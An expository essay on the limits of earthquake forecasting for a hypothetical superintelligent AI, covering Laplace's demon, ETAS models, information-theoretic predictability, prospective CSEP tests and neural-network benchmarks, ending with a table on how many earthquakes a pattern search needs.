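# Limits of forecasting for superintelligent AI in earthquakes, weather and other hard-to-predict physical systems

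## What it would mean for a superintelligence to forecast the physical world

Some physical systems are far easier to forecast than others. Astronomers can predict the times of eclipses centuries ahead, and meteorologists can forecast the weather well for several days. Seismologists know where most large earthquakes will strike and roughly how often, but they have never been able to predict when the next one will come. A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI far more capable than people. Whether it could forecast earthquakes as easily as astronomers forecast eclipses depends on what prevents seismologists from doing so now.

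### Laplace's intelligence

The idea that enough intelligence would give perfect foresight is more than two centuries old. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814; English translation 1902), the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knows, at one instant, every force in nature and the position of everything in it, and that can calculate the consequences. For this intelligence, he wrote, "nothing would be uncertain and the future, as the past, would be present". Later writers called it Laplace's demon.

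Laplace's evidence came from astronomy. Edmond Halley had recognised the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 as a single comet and predicted its return for the end of 1758 or the start of 1759. Alexis Clairaut then calculated how far Jupiter and Saturn would disturb its orbit, and predicted that it would pass closest to the Sun near the beginning of April 1759. It did so within a month of that date. Laplace then, much more boldly, extended the argument from comets to molecules, which is where the difficulties of forecasting weather and earthquakes arise. He held that a single molecule of air follows a path as regular as a planet's, and that only our ignorance makes the two look different.

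Laplace's intelligence needs the exact laws of nature, the exact state of the world at one moment, and enough computation to calculate the future from them. In practice, these come from different sources. People find laws by reasoning about what they observe, and a better reasoner might find them sooner. Computation comes from hardware and good algorithms, and knowledge of the state comes from instruments. A better reasoner can infer more from existing readings, but it cannot work out by reasoning alone exactly what a sensor would have recorded where none was installed.

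Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, define a superintelligence as something with arbitrarily high cognitive ability, or arbitrarily large computing power and memory, that must still obey the physical laws of our universe. Real computers are more limited, since they need energy, space and time, but whatever this superintelligence cannot do, no weaker AI can do either. A superintelligence would still have to measure the Earth's crust with instruments of finite precision. This matters because Heninger and Johnson argue that in some systems, a nearly exact starting point does not give a nearly exact forecast.

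Existing AI is capable but falls short of this definition. OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves that had been open since 1991, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026). Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026) describes how dozens of AI agents turned a proof of about 15,000 pages into a computer-checked one in 24 days. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's model now forecasts hurricanes three days ahead about as well as earlier models did two days ahead.

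### Predictions, forecasts and two kinds of predictability

In April 2009 an earthquake killed more than 300 people in and around the Italian city of L'Aquila. The Italian government then asked an international commission what warning scientists could offer. The commission's report, *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (Jordan, Chen and colleagues, 2011), strictly distinguishes predictions from forecasts. A prediction states that an earthquake in a given range of sizes will strike a given region within a given period. It turns out true or false, and an earthquake that occurs without an alarm counts as a failure to predict. A forecast gives a probability, above zero and below one, for the same event.

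Usage varies outside the commission. The US Geological Survey (USGS), the government's earthquake agency, mostly uses "forecast" for aftershocks, according to its explainer *What is the difference between earthquake early warning, earthquake forecasts, earthquake probabilities*. The commission's distinction is more useful because it separates two very different achievements.

In an example from Jordan and colleagues, long-run averages put the chance of an earthquake in some small area and short period at 0.01%, and then a burst of small earthquakes raises it to 1%. Identifying that hundredfold increase is a real success for the forecaster, but the earthquake will most likely not happen. A forecaster who sounded an alarm in every such case would be wrong 99 times in 100, but would miss every earthquake by never sounding one. Short-term probabilities of large earthquakes are nearly always this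 low, typically below 1% a day. So forecasts can improve a great deal before anyone can make a usable prediction.

A prediction also has to be specific enough that it could turn out to be wrong. A prediction that an earthquake above magnitude 4 will hit somewhere in Italy within a year is almost certain to come true, but it is useless because it adds nothing to what we already know from the long-run average.

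Laplace used three urns to illustrate how information changes a probability. One urn contains only black balls and the other two only white. Someone who knows only this gives a one in three chance that a ball drawn from the third urn will be black. The chance rises to one half if they learn that the first urn contains white balls, and to certainty if they learn that the second does too. Laplace thought all uncertainty came from lacking some fact that would settle the matter. For earthquakes, we can ask whether such a fact exists before the fault breaks and, if it does, whether anyone could learn it.

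The first of these is a question about intrinsic predictability, which Jordan (2006), in *Earthquake Predictability, Brick by Brick*, defined as the degree to which a fault system's earlier behaviour encodes its future earthquakes. Zhuang and Sornette (2026), in *How to quantify earthquake predictability?*, contrast it with practical predictability, the part that a given forecasting model captures. Their example is a coin that lands heads one time in four. Even a forecaster who knows the coin perfectly can do no better than give heads a 25% chance on every toss, while one who puts the chance at 40% can improve by studying the coin.

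If the laws of nature are deterministic, as Laplace believed, the exact state of every atom fixes the future, and coins, weather and faults are all intrinsically predictable in the strictest sense. But no instrument can record that state. The limit on a superintelligence's forecasts therefore lies somewhere between what today's models achieve and what nature fixes in advance, and it depends on what a physical observer could measure.

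### How earthquakes happen

A fault is a break in the Earth's crust along which rock can slide. Most damaging earthquakes occur on existing faults, at depths of less than 50 kilometres. The tectonic plates, the slabs that make up the Earth's outer shell, move steadily past each other while friction keeps the fault from slipping. The rock bends and stress builds, for decades on the fastest faults and for centuries or millennia on others. When the stress exceeds what the fault can withstand, the fault slips, the rock on both sides springs back, friction recovers and stress starts to build again. This account, called elastic rebound, goes back to the geophysicist H. F. Reid, who applied it to the 1906 San Francisco earthquake.

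The time between earthquakes can vary widely, because a rupture may release only part of the stress and every earthquake changes the stress on neighbouring faults. If elastic rebound were the only process involved, earthquakes would come at nearly regular intervals.

The slip starts on a small patch, the nucleation zone, and spreads across the fault, sending out seismic waves. A rupture that stops after a few metres makes an earthquake that nobody feels, while one that runs for hundreds of kilometres can destroy cities. Seismologists express the size as a moment magnitude, which they calculate from the area of fault that slipped and how far it slipped. The scale is logarithmic, and one step up means about 30 times more energy, according to *How Often Do Earthquakes Occur?*, a guide from the American seismological consortium IRIS.

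Small earthquakes vastly outnumber large ones, and they do so in a very regular way. The Gutenberg-Richter law relates N, the number of earthquakes above a magnitude M in some large region and long period, to M itself:

log₁₀ N = a − bM

Here *a* sets the overall level of activity, and *b* is usually close to 1, so each added unit of magnitude makes earthquakes about ten times rarer. USGS's *Lists, Maps, and Statistics* shows this pattern worldwide. Between 2000 and 2021, the average year had 1,613 earthquakes of magnitude 5 to 5.9, 137 of magnitude 6 to 6.9, 14 of magnitude 7 to 7.9, and 1.2 of magnitude 8 or more. Each count is ten to twelve times smaller than the one before. Since the energy per earthquake rises thirtyfold with each unit of magnitude, the few largest earthquakes release most of the energy.

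The law describes averages. The world had 23 earthquakes of magnitude 7 to 7.9 in 2010 and six in 2017. Nobody can use the law to predict which years will have more earthquakes, let alone which fault will break. The law must also fail at the largest magnitudes, because faults have finite length.

Earthquakes also cluster, which makes their timing partly forecastable. Almost every large earthquake sets off aftershocks. Their number grows steeply with the size of the main shock, and their rate falls roughly in inverse proportion to the time since it, so the rate after ten days is about a tenth of the rate after one day. Seismologists build these rules into the Epidemic-Type Aftershock Sequence (ETAS) model, the standard statistical model of earthquake rates. They call an earthquake a foreshock if a larger one follows it, so they can identify foreshocks only in hindsight. USGS estimates that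 any given earthquake has about a 5% chance of being followed by a larger one nearby within a week.

### Why earthquakes are the test case

According to USGS, no scientist has ever predicted a major earthquake, if a prediction must give the date and time, the place and the magnitude. USGS does not expect to learn how in the foreseeable future. The closest counterexample is the destructive earthquake at Haicheng, China, in February 1975. Small earthquakes and odd animal behaviour prompted a warning, and people left their homes in the hours before the earthquake. The warning probably saved many lives, though Jordan and colleagues note that researchers have since questioned how formal the prediction was, and similar schemes have not repeated the success. The next large earthquake in China came without any such warning signs and killed thousands.

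Researchers have tried to predict individual earthquakes, so far without success. A stretch of the San Andreas fault near Parkfield, California, produced six similar earthquakes of about magnitude 6 between 1857 and 1966, on average 22 years apart. USGS estimated with 95% confidence that the next would come before January 1993, and researchers filled the area with instruments to record whatever preceded it, but the earthquake did not come until 2004. Others have looked for precursors, measurable changes before an earthquake that carry information about it, in radon levels, groundwater, electromagnetic signals and much else. By 1994 an international panel had reviewed 40 proposed precursors, rejecting 31 and admitting five to a preliminary list. None of the five has since led to a working method of prediction.

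*New Forecasting Research Could Help Millions Living in Earthquake-prone Regions* (Environmental News Network, October 2026) covers a test, led by the University of Bristol, of more than 50,000 next-day earthquake forecasts for California. The forecasts came from 27 models that ran automatically for over a decade, and the researchers compared them with almost 600 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more. They found the strongest evidence so far that such models reliably describe the next day's pattern of activity. But the seismologist Leila Mizrahi points out that the models in official use do not give large earthquakes a high probability in advance. She adds that nobody knows whether true prediction will ever be possible.

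Neural networks have made seismologists far better at detecting small earthquakes in noisy records, but they have not yet changed earthquake forecasting much. *Earthquake Aftershock Forecasting using Conditional Generative Models* (2026) acknowledges that forecasting has proved harder for them. Weather is a good comparison because the same techniques have transformed forecasting there.

### Four ways past a barrier

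Scientists offer several explanations for the failure to predict earthquakes. Records may be too short and faults too hard to observe. The crust may be in a critical state, in which any small rupture can grow into a large one. Tiny errors in the starting data may grow until the forecast is useless, and a simulation detailed enough to help may take too much computing power to run. More than one of these explanations may be true. They call for different remedies, so it makes sense to ask the same questions about each.

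- Would better reasoning lift the barrier? There is clearly some room. Jordan wrote in 2006 that no existing model adequately described how a fault ruptures, because the physics of failing rock under extreme conditions was still unknown. A superintelligence might work it out, or find a pattern in old records that everyone has missed.
- Would more computation, with the laws and data as they are?
- Would more measurement? This includes denser networks of sensors and instruments closer to the faults, but also plain waiting, since no instrument can record an earthquake that has not happened yet.
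- Would intervention? Laplace's intelligence only watches. An AI that could act on the crust or the atmosphere might make the system easier to forecast, or make the forecast unnecessary. Experiments in deep boreholes have already shown that small changes in stress can set off earthquakes.

A barrier that survives all four would remain for a superintelligence.

It also matters how we know that a limit exists. Some limits follow from a mathematical proof, but the proof applies to a set of equations, and only observation can show whether the Earth's crust behaves like those equations. Other limits are inferred from measurements, such as the rate at which errors grow, and are only as reliable as the data and the range of conditions measured. The weakest evidence is for apparent limits inferred only from what people have managed so far. The failure to predict earthquakes for more than a century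 is, by itself, evidence of this kind.

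## How much of earthquake behaviour is predictable, and how much models capture

How much earthquake prediction can improve depends on how far the past constrains future earthquakes and how much of that constraint today's models already use. We cannot infer either from a century of failed predictions. In July 2026, Zhuang and Sornette set out a method for expressing both in the same units. They borrowed it from information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty that Claude Shannon developed in 1948.

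### Entropy, log-loss and a biased coin

Entropy measures how uncertain the outcome of a process is. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

Because entropy is defined with a logarithm, the entropy of two independent coins is the sum of their separate entropies. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A fair coin has an entropy of 0.693 nats, or one bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of zero. Zhuang and Sornette's coin, which lands heads one time in four, has an entropy of 0.562 nats.

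Log-loss scores a forecast by taking minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that happened. If a coin lands heads a quarter of the time, someone who forecasts a 25% chance of heads loses 1.386 nats when it lands heads and 0.288 nats when it lands tails. The average loss is 0.562 nats, which is exactly the coin's entropy. Every other fixed forecast does worse. A forecast of 40%, for example, loses 0.612 nats on average, and the extra 0.050 comes from being wrong about the coin. Even someone who knows the coin's odds exactly cannot average less than the entropy without learning something about the individual toss.

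In this framework, predictability is the entropy of a completely random process minus the entropy of the real one. With two outcomes, the completely random process is a fair coin, which has an entropy of 0.693 nats per toss. The biased coin's entropy is 0.562, so its predictability is about 0.131 nats per toss. This is the most that anyone can gain over a forecaster who always says 50%.

### How ETAS works

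For earthquakes, the counterpart of the fair coin is a Poisson process. Earthquakes in such a process arrive at a constant average rate, and each is independent of all the others. Real earthquakes cluster, and the ETAS model, which the statistician Yosihiko Ogata introduced in 1988, describes the clustering with a formula for the changing rate:

λ(t) = μ + Σ κ(mᵢ) g(t − tᵢ)

Here λ(t) is the expected number of earthquakes per day at time t, given all the earthquakes so far. The constant μ is the background rate, the rate of earthquakes caused by the slow loading of faults and not by earlier earthquakes. The sum runs over every earlier earthquake in the catalogue. Each one adds an amount to the current rate that depends on its magnitude mᵢ and the time since it struck, t − tᵢ.

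The function κ(m) = A exp[α(m − m₀)] is the average number of aftershocks that an earthquake of magnitude m triggers directly. Here m₀ is the smallest magnitude in the catalogue, A is the average number for an earthquake of that magnitude, and α sets how fast the number grows with magnitude. The function g(t) = [(p − 1)/c] (1 + t/c)^(−p) distributes these aftershocks over time. It stays nearly constant for a short period c, then decays as a power of the elapsed time. The magnitude of each new earthquake is a random draw from the Gutenberg-Richter law, independent of earlier earthquakes. Most versions in official use also include a function that distributes aftershocks in space around the earthquake that triggered them.

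Aftershocks can trigger aftershocks of their own. The average number of direct aftershocks per earthquake is the branching ratio, ρ, and a background earthquake starts a family that averages 1 + ρ + ρ² + … = 1/(1 − ρ) earthquakes, counting itself. Zhuang and Sornette simulated a catalogue with a branching ratio of 0.81, which implies an average family of about 5.3 earthquakes. At a ratio of 1 or more, the average family would be infinitely large and the model would have no finite average rate.

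In that simulated catalogue, about 19% of the earthquakes are background events, whose timing is purely random, so ETAS contains no information about when a new family of earthquakes will start. It does give a good idea of when aftershocks are likely, and it allows for the small chance that an aftershock is larger than the earthquake before it.

The advantage of ETAS over a constant-rate forecast, if ETAS is the true process, is

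G = E[λ log(λ/λ̄)]

where λ̄ is the long-run average rate and E stands for the average over time. If the rate never changed, λ/λ̄ would always be 1 and G would be zero. Dividing G by λ̄ gives the information gain per earthquake. Suppose that a region spends a tenth of the time at five times its average rate, so that half of its earthquakes fall in that tenth. A forecaster who always knows the current rate then gains about 0.51 nats per earthquake over one who knows only the average. In other words, the rate they give at the times when earthquakes actually strike is typically about 1.7 times the average.

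G rises when the branching ratio is higher, when aftershocks cluster more tightly in time, and when α is larger, so that large earthquakes trigger a greater share of the aftershocks. Above a certain value of α, rare large earthquakes dominate the calculation and G rises steeply. Most of what ETAS can forecast is therefore aftershocks of earthquakes that have already happened.

Even a large gain in nats may be of little use for prediction. In the earlier example, a burst of small earthquakes raises the chance of a large one from 0.01% to 1%. A forecaster who noticed the burst gains log 100, or 4.6 nats, if the large earthquake comes, but about 99% of alarms raised after such bursts would still be false.

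### What a better model could still gain

Seismologists now mostly compare new models with ETAS and not with a constant rate. Zhuang and Sornette connect the two comparisons by splitting total predictability into three parts:

H(random) − H(true) = [H(random) − L(ETAS)] + [L(ETAS) − L(new)] + [L(new) − H(true)]

L is a model's average log-loss on real earthquakes. The brackets show, in order, what ETAS already captures, what a new model adds, and what remains between the new model and the best possible forecast. For the coin, suppose an old model puts the chance of heads at 40% and a new one puts it at 30%. Of the 0.131 nats available, the old model captures 0.081, the new one adds 0.044, and 0.006 remain.

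A superintelligence could improve on ETAS by at most the sum of the last two brackets. We can calculate that limit for the coin because we know its true probability, but nobody knows H(true) for earthquakes. Any model's average log-loss puts an upper bound on H(true), since no model can beat the true process in the long run. If a new model beats ETAS, we learn that ETAS had room for improvement, but we can't conclude from any number of failed attempts that little room is left, because a better model may exist that nobody has tried.

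H(true) also depends on what the forecaster can observe. A forecast of 25% is the best possible for someone who sees only the record of past tosses, but someone who could film the coin in the air and calculate its flight would do much better. Likewise, earthquakes may be much more predictable to someone who knows the stress on every fault as well as the catalogue. In this framework, the value of an extra measurement is the amount by which it reduces the entropy of future earthquakes. Only data available before the earthquake count, because many signals come from the earthquake itself. No proposed precursor has so far been shown to improve forecasts consistently in this way.

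One way to detect unused structure without building a better model is to compare a model's score on real data with its score on data it generated itself. The forecaster who believes that the coin lands heads 40% of the time has an average loss of 0.673 nats on simulated tosses of such a coin, but only 0.612 on the real one. The real coin is more regular than the model, so a better forecast must exist. Zhuang and Sornette suggest that ETAS may also do better on real catalogues than on its own simulations, because fault shapes and long-lasting differences in stress constrain real earthquakes in ways that a simple ETAS model leaves out.

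They do not measure how large this effect is for ETAS. Failing the check shows that a model is wrong, but a model can pass it and still miss nearly all of the predictable pattern in earthquakes. For example, a constant-rate model with the correct average rate has the same expected loss on its own simulations as on real earthquakes, however strongly the real ones cluster.

### Ten years of daily forecasts in California

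A model can look good on past earthquakes because its builders already knew about them. Researchers in the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), an international network, guard against this with prospective tests. They fix the region, period, magnitude range and scoring method in advance, then let the models run. Bayona, Werner and colleagues (2024) report in *How Good are Next-Day Earthquake Forecasts?* that CSEP's testing centres in California, Japan, Italy, New Zealand and China have hosted more than 440 models since 2007.

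Testing forecasts on new earthquakes can change the results. In 2014 researchers combined HKJ, a fixed map of earthquake rates based on past small earthquakes, with other long-term forecasts. Some of these hybrids significantly outperformed HKJ on past data. *Prospective evaluation of multiplicative hybrid earthquake forecasting* reports that when researchers scored 16 of them on 40 new earthquakes between 2011 and 2020, the hybrids no longer had a significant advantage.

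CSEP also ran the Californian test of next-day forecasts described earlier, from August 2007 to August 2018, with models built by nine research groups. *A benchmark database of ten years of prospective next-day earthquake forecasts* (Serafini, Bayona and colleagues, 2025) explains that each model gave an expected number of earthquakes for the next 24 hours in every grid cell, separately for each magnitude band. The cells were roughly 10 kilometres across.

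In *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with decadal prospective observations in California*, about a quarter of the 27 models were consistent with the number of earthquakes that occurred, about two thirds with their locations, and 95% with their magnitudes. "Consistent" means that what happened fell within the model's range of plausible outcomes. The high score for magnitudes is the least impressive of the three, because a model needs little more than the Gutenberg-Richter law to get it.

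The models were weakest at forecasting the number of earthquakes. Early results in *A Decade of Prospective Evaluations of One-Day Seismicity Forecasts for California* (2023) showed that most models forecast too many, especially in quiet periods. Part of the difficulty is that earthquakes are spread unevenly over time. In the supplementary material to the main study, Bayona, Serafini and colleagues list 214 earthquakes between January 2009 and September 2010, a period that includes the magnitude 7.2 El Mayor-Cucapah earthquake, and only 38 between October 2016 and August 2018.

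A vague forecast can pass a consistency test, so the researchers also scored the models against each other and against the unchanging HKJ map. Newer models did better than older ones, and models fitted to smaller earthquakes did better than models fitted only to larger ones. The strength of the second finding is unclear because a caption in the supplement describes the gains as insignificant but gives p-values that would make them significant.

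These results mostly concern small and moderate earthquakes. For magnitude 4.95 and above, Bayona and colleagues had only seven earthquakes to test the models on between January 2013 and July 2016, and six between October 2016 and August 2018. With so few, a single earthquake can change the models' ranking. The test therefore provides very little evidence on whether any of the models can assign a higher probability to a damaging earthquake before it strikes.

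*A decade-long pseudo-prospective evaluation of UCERF3-ETAS next-day seismicity forecasts* (Serafini, Bayona and colleagues, 2026) tests a more elaborate model on the same decade. UCERF3-ETAS joins ETAS to a long-term model of California's faults, in which stress builds up and ruptures release it. The researchers ran it after the fact, but gave it only the data from before each day it forecast. They generated 100,000 simulated catalogues for each day and compared them with 17,655 real earthquakes of magnitude 2.5 or more. The model gained information over the 27 older models in most periods. During swarms, which are bursts of earthquakes without one dominant main shock, its gain fell to zero or below against models with a more flexible component that does not assume a fixed formula, so those models captured something that the most advanced version of ETAS still missed.

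### Neural networks against ETAS

ETAS has only a handful of adjustable parameters. Neural networks have many more, and catalogues now hold hundreds of thousands of earthquakes to train them on. Most attempts to beat ETAS with neural networks have used neural point processes, which also forecast earthquakes one at a time but use a network to learn from data how past earthquakes affect the current rate. RECAST, an early example from 2023, forecast the timing of earthquakes in southern California moderately better than a version of ETAS that ignores locations, when trained on more than about 10,000 earthquakes.

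Machine-learning researchers compared their models on a dataset of Japanese earthquakes that was badly suited to the purpose. Stockman, Lawson and Werner (2024), in *EarthquakeNPP*, point out that it excluded November 2010 to December 2011 as an outlier, which removed the magnitude 9.0 Tohoku earthquake, the largest recorded in Japan. It also alternated training and test periods, so a model could learn from the aftershocks of earthquakes it was later tested on. None of the comparisons on this dataset included a full ETAS model that covered both times and locations.

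EarthquakeNPP, formally published in March 2026, replaces earlier benchmarks. It uses Californian earthquake catalogues from 1971 to 2021, always tests models on a later period than the one they were trained on, and includes a version of ETAS good enough for official use. Stockman and colleagues tested five neural models that earlier papers had presented as promising for earthquakes, and none outperformed ETAS overall.

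Three of the five produce likelihoods, so they can be compared directly with ETAS. They scored close to ETAS on timing, and in some cases marginally better, but ETAS scored better on location every time. The other two, SMASH and DSTPP, can only generate simulated earthquakes, so Stockman and colleagues used CSEP's consistency tests on them, with 10,000 simulations for each day. The table shows the percentage of test days on which each model passed the test for the number of earthquakes and the test for their locations. A perfect model would pass on about 95% of days.

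| Catalogue | ETAS (number / location) | SMASH (number / location) | DSTPP (number / location) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of California | 95.8 / 92.0 | 86.2 / 68.6 | 86.7 / 88.6 |
| Southern California | 92.6 / 88.3 | 69.6 / 51.1 | 27.4 / 6.1 |
| San Jacinto fault, reanalysed recordings | 95.4 / 91.7 | 81.7 / 55.6 | 85.7 / 85.7 |
| Salton Sea, reanalysed recordings | 93.6 / 90.9 | 75.8 / 53.6 | 87.7 / 88.8 |
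| San Jacinto fault, dense network | 88.3 / 86.6 | 69.3 / 84.5 | 0.5 / 30.9 |

The neural models did worst in the days after large earthquakes because none of them took magnitudes into account, so a magnitude 7 earthquake had the same influence on the forecast as a magnitude 3. Some also used as few as the last 20 earthquakes, whereas ETAS uses the whole record. The neural models did better in quiet periods because the background rate drifts over time and ETAS holds it constant. Including southern Californian earthquakes down to magnitude 2.0 instead of 3.0 also improved their forecasts of timing relative to ETAS, which suggests that small earthquakes contain information that ETAS does not fully use.

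Tian, Stockman and colleagues (2026), in *Can Domain-Informed Design Improve Neural Spatio-Temporal Point Processes for Earthquake Forecasting?*, gave DeepSTPP, one of the five models, magnitudes and a longer record of past earthquakes from a Chinese catalogue. They found that it benefited little from either addition because its architecture had a short memory and spread its attention too thinly over long records.

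### Hybrids and reanalyses in 2026

Combining ETAS with a neural network has worked better than replacing ETAS with one. In *Scaling-law-informed neural point processes for earthquake sequence forecasting*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built Fusion, a network that takes both the ETAS rate and the last 20 earthquakes as input. They tested how well it forecast the timing of earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more around Amatrice and Norcia in central Italy in 2016 and 2017. In three test periods, Fusion gave a higher likelihood than ETAS did to 54.9%, 58.4% and 57.3% of the earthquakes. It also had the best average timing score on all five EarthquakeNPP catalogues.

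In these comparisons, Fusion had data on much smaller earthquakes, down to magnitude 1.2 in Italy, while ETAS had only those of magnitude 3 and above. Xiong and colleagues justify this by arguing that ETAS becomes unreliable when a catalogue misses many small events, as most do just after a large earthquake. But part of Fusion's lead comes from the extra data. When they removed the small earthquakes from Fusion's data, its lead shrank, and with a cut-off above about magnitude 2.3, ETAS often matched or beat it. The test also left out locations and used only past earthquakes. Still, the result fits EarthquakeNPP's finding that data on small earthquakes help forecast when larger ones will occur.

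*Earthquake Aftershock Forecasting using Conditional Generative Models* presents QuakeGen, a model that generates whole maps of possible future earthquakes rather than one earthquake at a time. It uses the same diffusion technique as image generators and was trained on 2,046 aftershock sequences from around the world between 1990 and 2023. It was tested on 80 main shocks from 2024 and 2025. For each, the model received only data from the preceding month and the first 1.6 hours of aftershocks.

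QuakeGen placed aftershocks more accurately than the Reasenberg-Jones model, which USGS uses for its aftershock forecasts, over every period from three hours to 30 days. Reasenberg-Jones spreads aftershocks in a circle, but real ones follow the fault. After the magnitude 7.5 earthquake on Japan's Noto Peninsula in January 2024, aftershocks stretched for about 150 kilometres, and QuakeGen reproduced this shape from the early aftershocks alone. For the largest earthquake in the test, a magnitude 8.8 off Kamchatka, QuakeGen forecast too few aftershocks and missed part of the rupture's length.

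ETAS is a stronger baseline than Reasenberg-Jones, so the comparison with ETAS in southern California matters more. On earthquakes there from 2016 and 2017, a single QuakeGen model scored higher on both timing and location than two ETAS models, each tuned to its own area. According to the paper's summary, however, it only matched them. Either result is better than what the neural point processes achieved on the same data, but the test covered only two small areas and two past years.

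Other apparent successes have shrunk under closer inspection. In *Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse Earthquake Counts*, Alim (2026) re-evaluated his own neural model of weekly earthquake counts in the Tian Shan and Pamir mountains. The original version had beaten a simple linear model. When Alim gave the linear model a separate baseline for each of the region's 17 grid cells, the network's advantage fell to a statistically insignificant 3.4%. That advantage came entirely from one of the 4,420 combinations of cell and week, and without it the network was slightly worse. The network's difference from ETAS was 0.11%, indistinguishable from zero.

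The same reanalysis found that the standard way of using ETAS underestimated how often busy weeks occur. Six times in the test period, a cell had three or more earthquakes in a week. Under the usual assumption that counts vary around their forecast as in a Poisson process, the expected number of such cases was 0.72. Adding one parameter that lets the counts vary more widely raised this to 4.45, without a neural network. A blind test on data from 2024 to September 2026 again ruled out the Poisson assumption.

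QuakeGPT, a network that works like a language model, forecasts an index of how quiet a region has been, not individual earthquakes. Nanjo, Yazbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Nowcasting earthquakes with QuakeGPT off Hokkaido and Tohoku, Japan*, found a more basic problem in the published code, which let the network use the true values for the month it was supposed to forecast and for later months. They corrected this and retrained the network on 1,000 years of earthquakes that they had simulated with ETAS. It then forecast the next month's index almost perfectly, except when a new burst of earthquakes began. The index is a moving average over many months and changes little from one month to the next unless there is a burst, so the network failed in the case where a forecast would have been most useful.

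Köhler, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic and Alarm-Based Evaluation of a b-Value-Driven Deep Learning Earthquake Forecast*, looked for a signal in the *b*-value of the Gutenberg-Richter law, which varies from place to place and over time. Their network used daily maps of *b* in northern Japan to forecast earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more. With alarms covering 1% of the area and time, it caught 5.9% of the earthquakes, where random alarms would catch 1%. The 5.9% is based on only a handful of events, and its uncertainty runs from 1.2% to 11.8%. They did not test whether the network would improve an ETAS forecast, so the signal may partly overlap with the clustering that ETAS already describes.

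### A ceiling or poor models?

The models that lost to ETAS in EarthquakeNPP did so mostly because of their design. A forecast that ignores magnitudes and uses only the last 20 earthquakes would do badly after a large one in any case, so these losses don't show how predictable earthquakes are.

There is also direct evidence that ETAS is some way from the best possible forecast. In ETAS, an earthquake can only raise the rate of later ones, but real earthquakes can also make others less likely by relieving stress. Its usual form assumes that aftershocks spread equally in all directions and that the background rate is constant. Researchers have improved forecasts by correcting one or another of these simplifications, or by using smaller earthquakes, which would not have been possible if ETAS already captured everything in the catalogue.

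However, the improvements are modest, and nearly all of them improve forecasts of when and where earthquakes occur within sequences that are already under way. Magnitude forecasts have improved much less. *Earthquake magnitudes depend on seismic history* (2024) reports a gain of about 0.07 bits per earthquake over the Gutenberg-Richter law, and other researchers dispute even that. Models that calculate how each rupture changes the stress on nearby faults have seldom beaten ETAS in prospective tests either. If existing catalogues contained a strong and simple sign that a large earthquake was coming, one of these different approaches would probably have found it, but they could easily have missed a faint or complicated sign, especially because the tests included so few large earthquakes.

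A superintelligence with the same catalogues and no new instruments would almost certainly improve on ETAS somewhat, since existing hybrid models already do. It would probably forecast aftershocks and swarms noticeably better than anyone can now. It is unclear whether it could also predict the start of a new sequence. ETAS treats each start as random because nobody has found a reliable pattern, though nobody has ruled one out.

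## Too few large earthquakes and too little sight of the faults

Existing catalogues cannot settle the matter, partly because they usually contain at most one large earthquake for any one fault. They also omit most of the important properties of the fault itself, including the stress on the rock that has yet to break, the friction holding it in place and the pressure of the fluids in its pores. Better instruments could measure some of these properties, but recording more large earthquakes requires waiting for them to happen.

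### Short records of slow faults

Seismometers have covered the world for little more than a century, and frequent GPS readings of ground movement go back only a few decades. A fault that breaks every 200 years has about a one in ten chance of breaking during 20 years of such readings. Historical documents and trenches dug across faults reveal older earthquakes, but not what the faults were doing in the weeks before them.

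The Cascadia subduction zone, off the Pacific coast of North America, shows how much repetition helps prediction. About every 15 months, part of this plate boundary slips slowly, without strong shaking. *Automatic speech recognition predicts contemporaneous earthquake fault displacement* describes how researchers used machine learning on continuous seismic recordings to predict how fast the boundary was moving and how long remained before the next slow slip. Twenty years of recordings contain about 16 of these cycles. The last great earthquake on the same boundary was in January 1700, before seismometers existed.

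Parkfield seemed to be a rare case of a fault that repeated its earthquakes often enough to study. Its six earthquakes, in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, give only five intervals, of 24, 20, 21, 12 and 32 years. *Random forest forecasting of time to failure for Granite hydraulic fracturing* gives the error of the resulting 22-year estimate as 3.1 years. That is roughly the uncertainty in the average, but a single interval typically differed from the average by about seven years.

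If the five intervals are draws from a bell curve whose average and spread are both unknown, the chance of another earthquake before January 1993 was about 70%, and the chance of a wait at least as long as the actual 38 years was about 5%. The official forecast reached 95% by assuming that the 1934 earthquake had come a decade early in an otherwise regular series. Without 1934, the record does look very regular, but this assumption explains away two of only five intervals.

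When the earthquake finally came in 2004, the instruments around Parkfield recorded no obvious warning sign, and the rupture started at the opposite end of the segment from those of 1934 and 1966. The lack of a warning sign is good evidence that this earthquake had no large precursor, but much weaker evidence about other faults, or even about the next Parkfield earthquake.

The sample at Haicheng is even smaller. About 17 months after the successful warning there, an earthquake struck Tangshan, about 400 kilometres away, and killed about 240,000 people by the official count. It was not preceded by a burst of small earthquakes comparable to the one at Haicheng. One success and one failure are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 1% and 99%. Most bursts of small earthquakes are not followed by a larger one, so the warning at Haicheng succeeded partly because this burst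 was an exception.

### How many earthquakes a pattern search needs

A powerful AI could search old records for warning patterns far more thoroughly than people have. To see what this would achieve, suppose that each candidate pattern switches an alarm on for 10% of the time. A worthless pattern then has a one in ten chance of having its alarm on when any given earthquake strikes. Its chance of catching all of n earthquakes is 10⁻ⁿ. If the AI tries K independent patterns, the expected number of worthless ones with a perfect record is

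K × 10⁻ⁿ

Suppose an AI searches a million worthless patterns, each with a one-in-ten chance of catching any given earthquake. With six earthquakes, as at Parkfield before 2004, we should expect one pattern to catch them all by chance. With eight, the expected number of perfect records falls to 0.01. But if the AI searches a trillion such patterns with only six earthquakes, about a million will catch all six, and we couldn't tell them from a real one by their records.

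The table shows how many earthquakes a search needs before the expected number of chance successes falls to 0.01.

| Independent patterns searched | Alarm on 10% of the time | Alarm on 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 million | 8 | 4 |
| 1 trillion | 14 | 7 |
| 10³⁰ | 32 | 16 |

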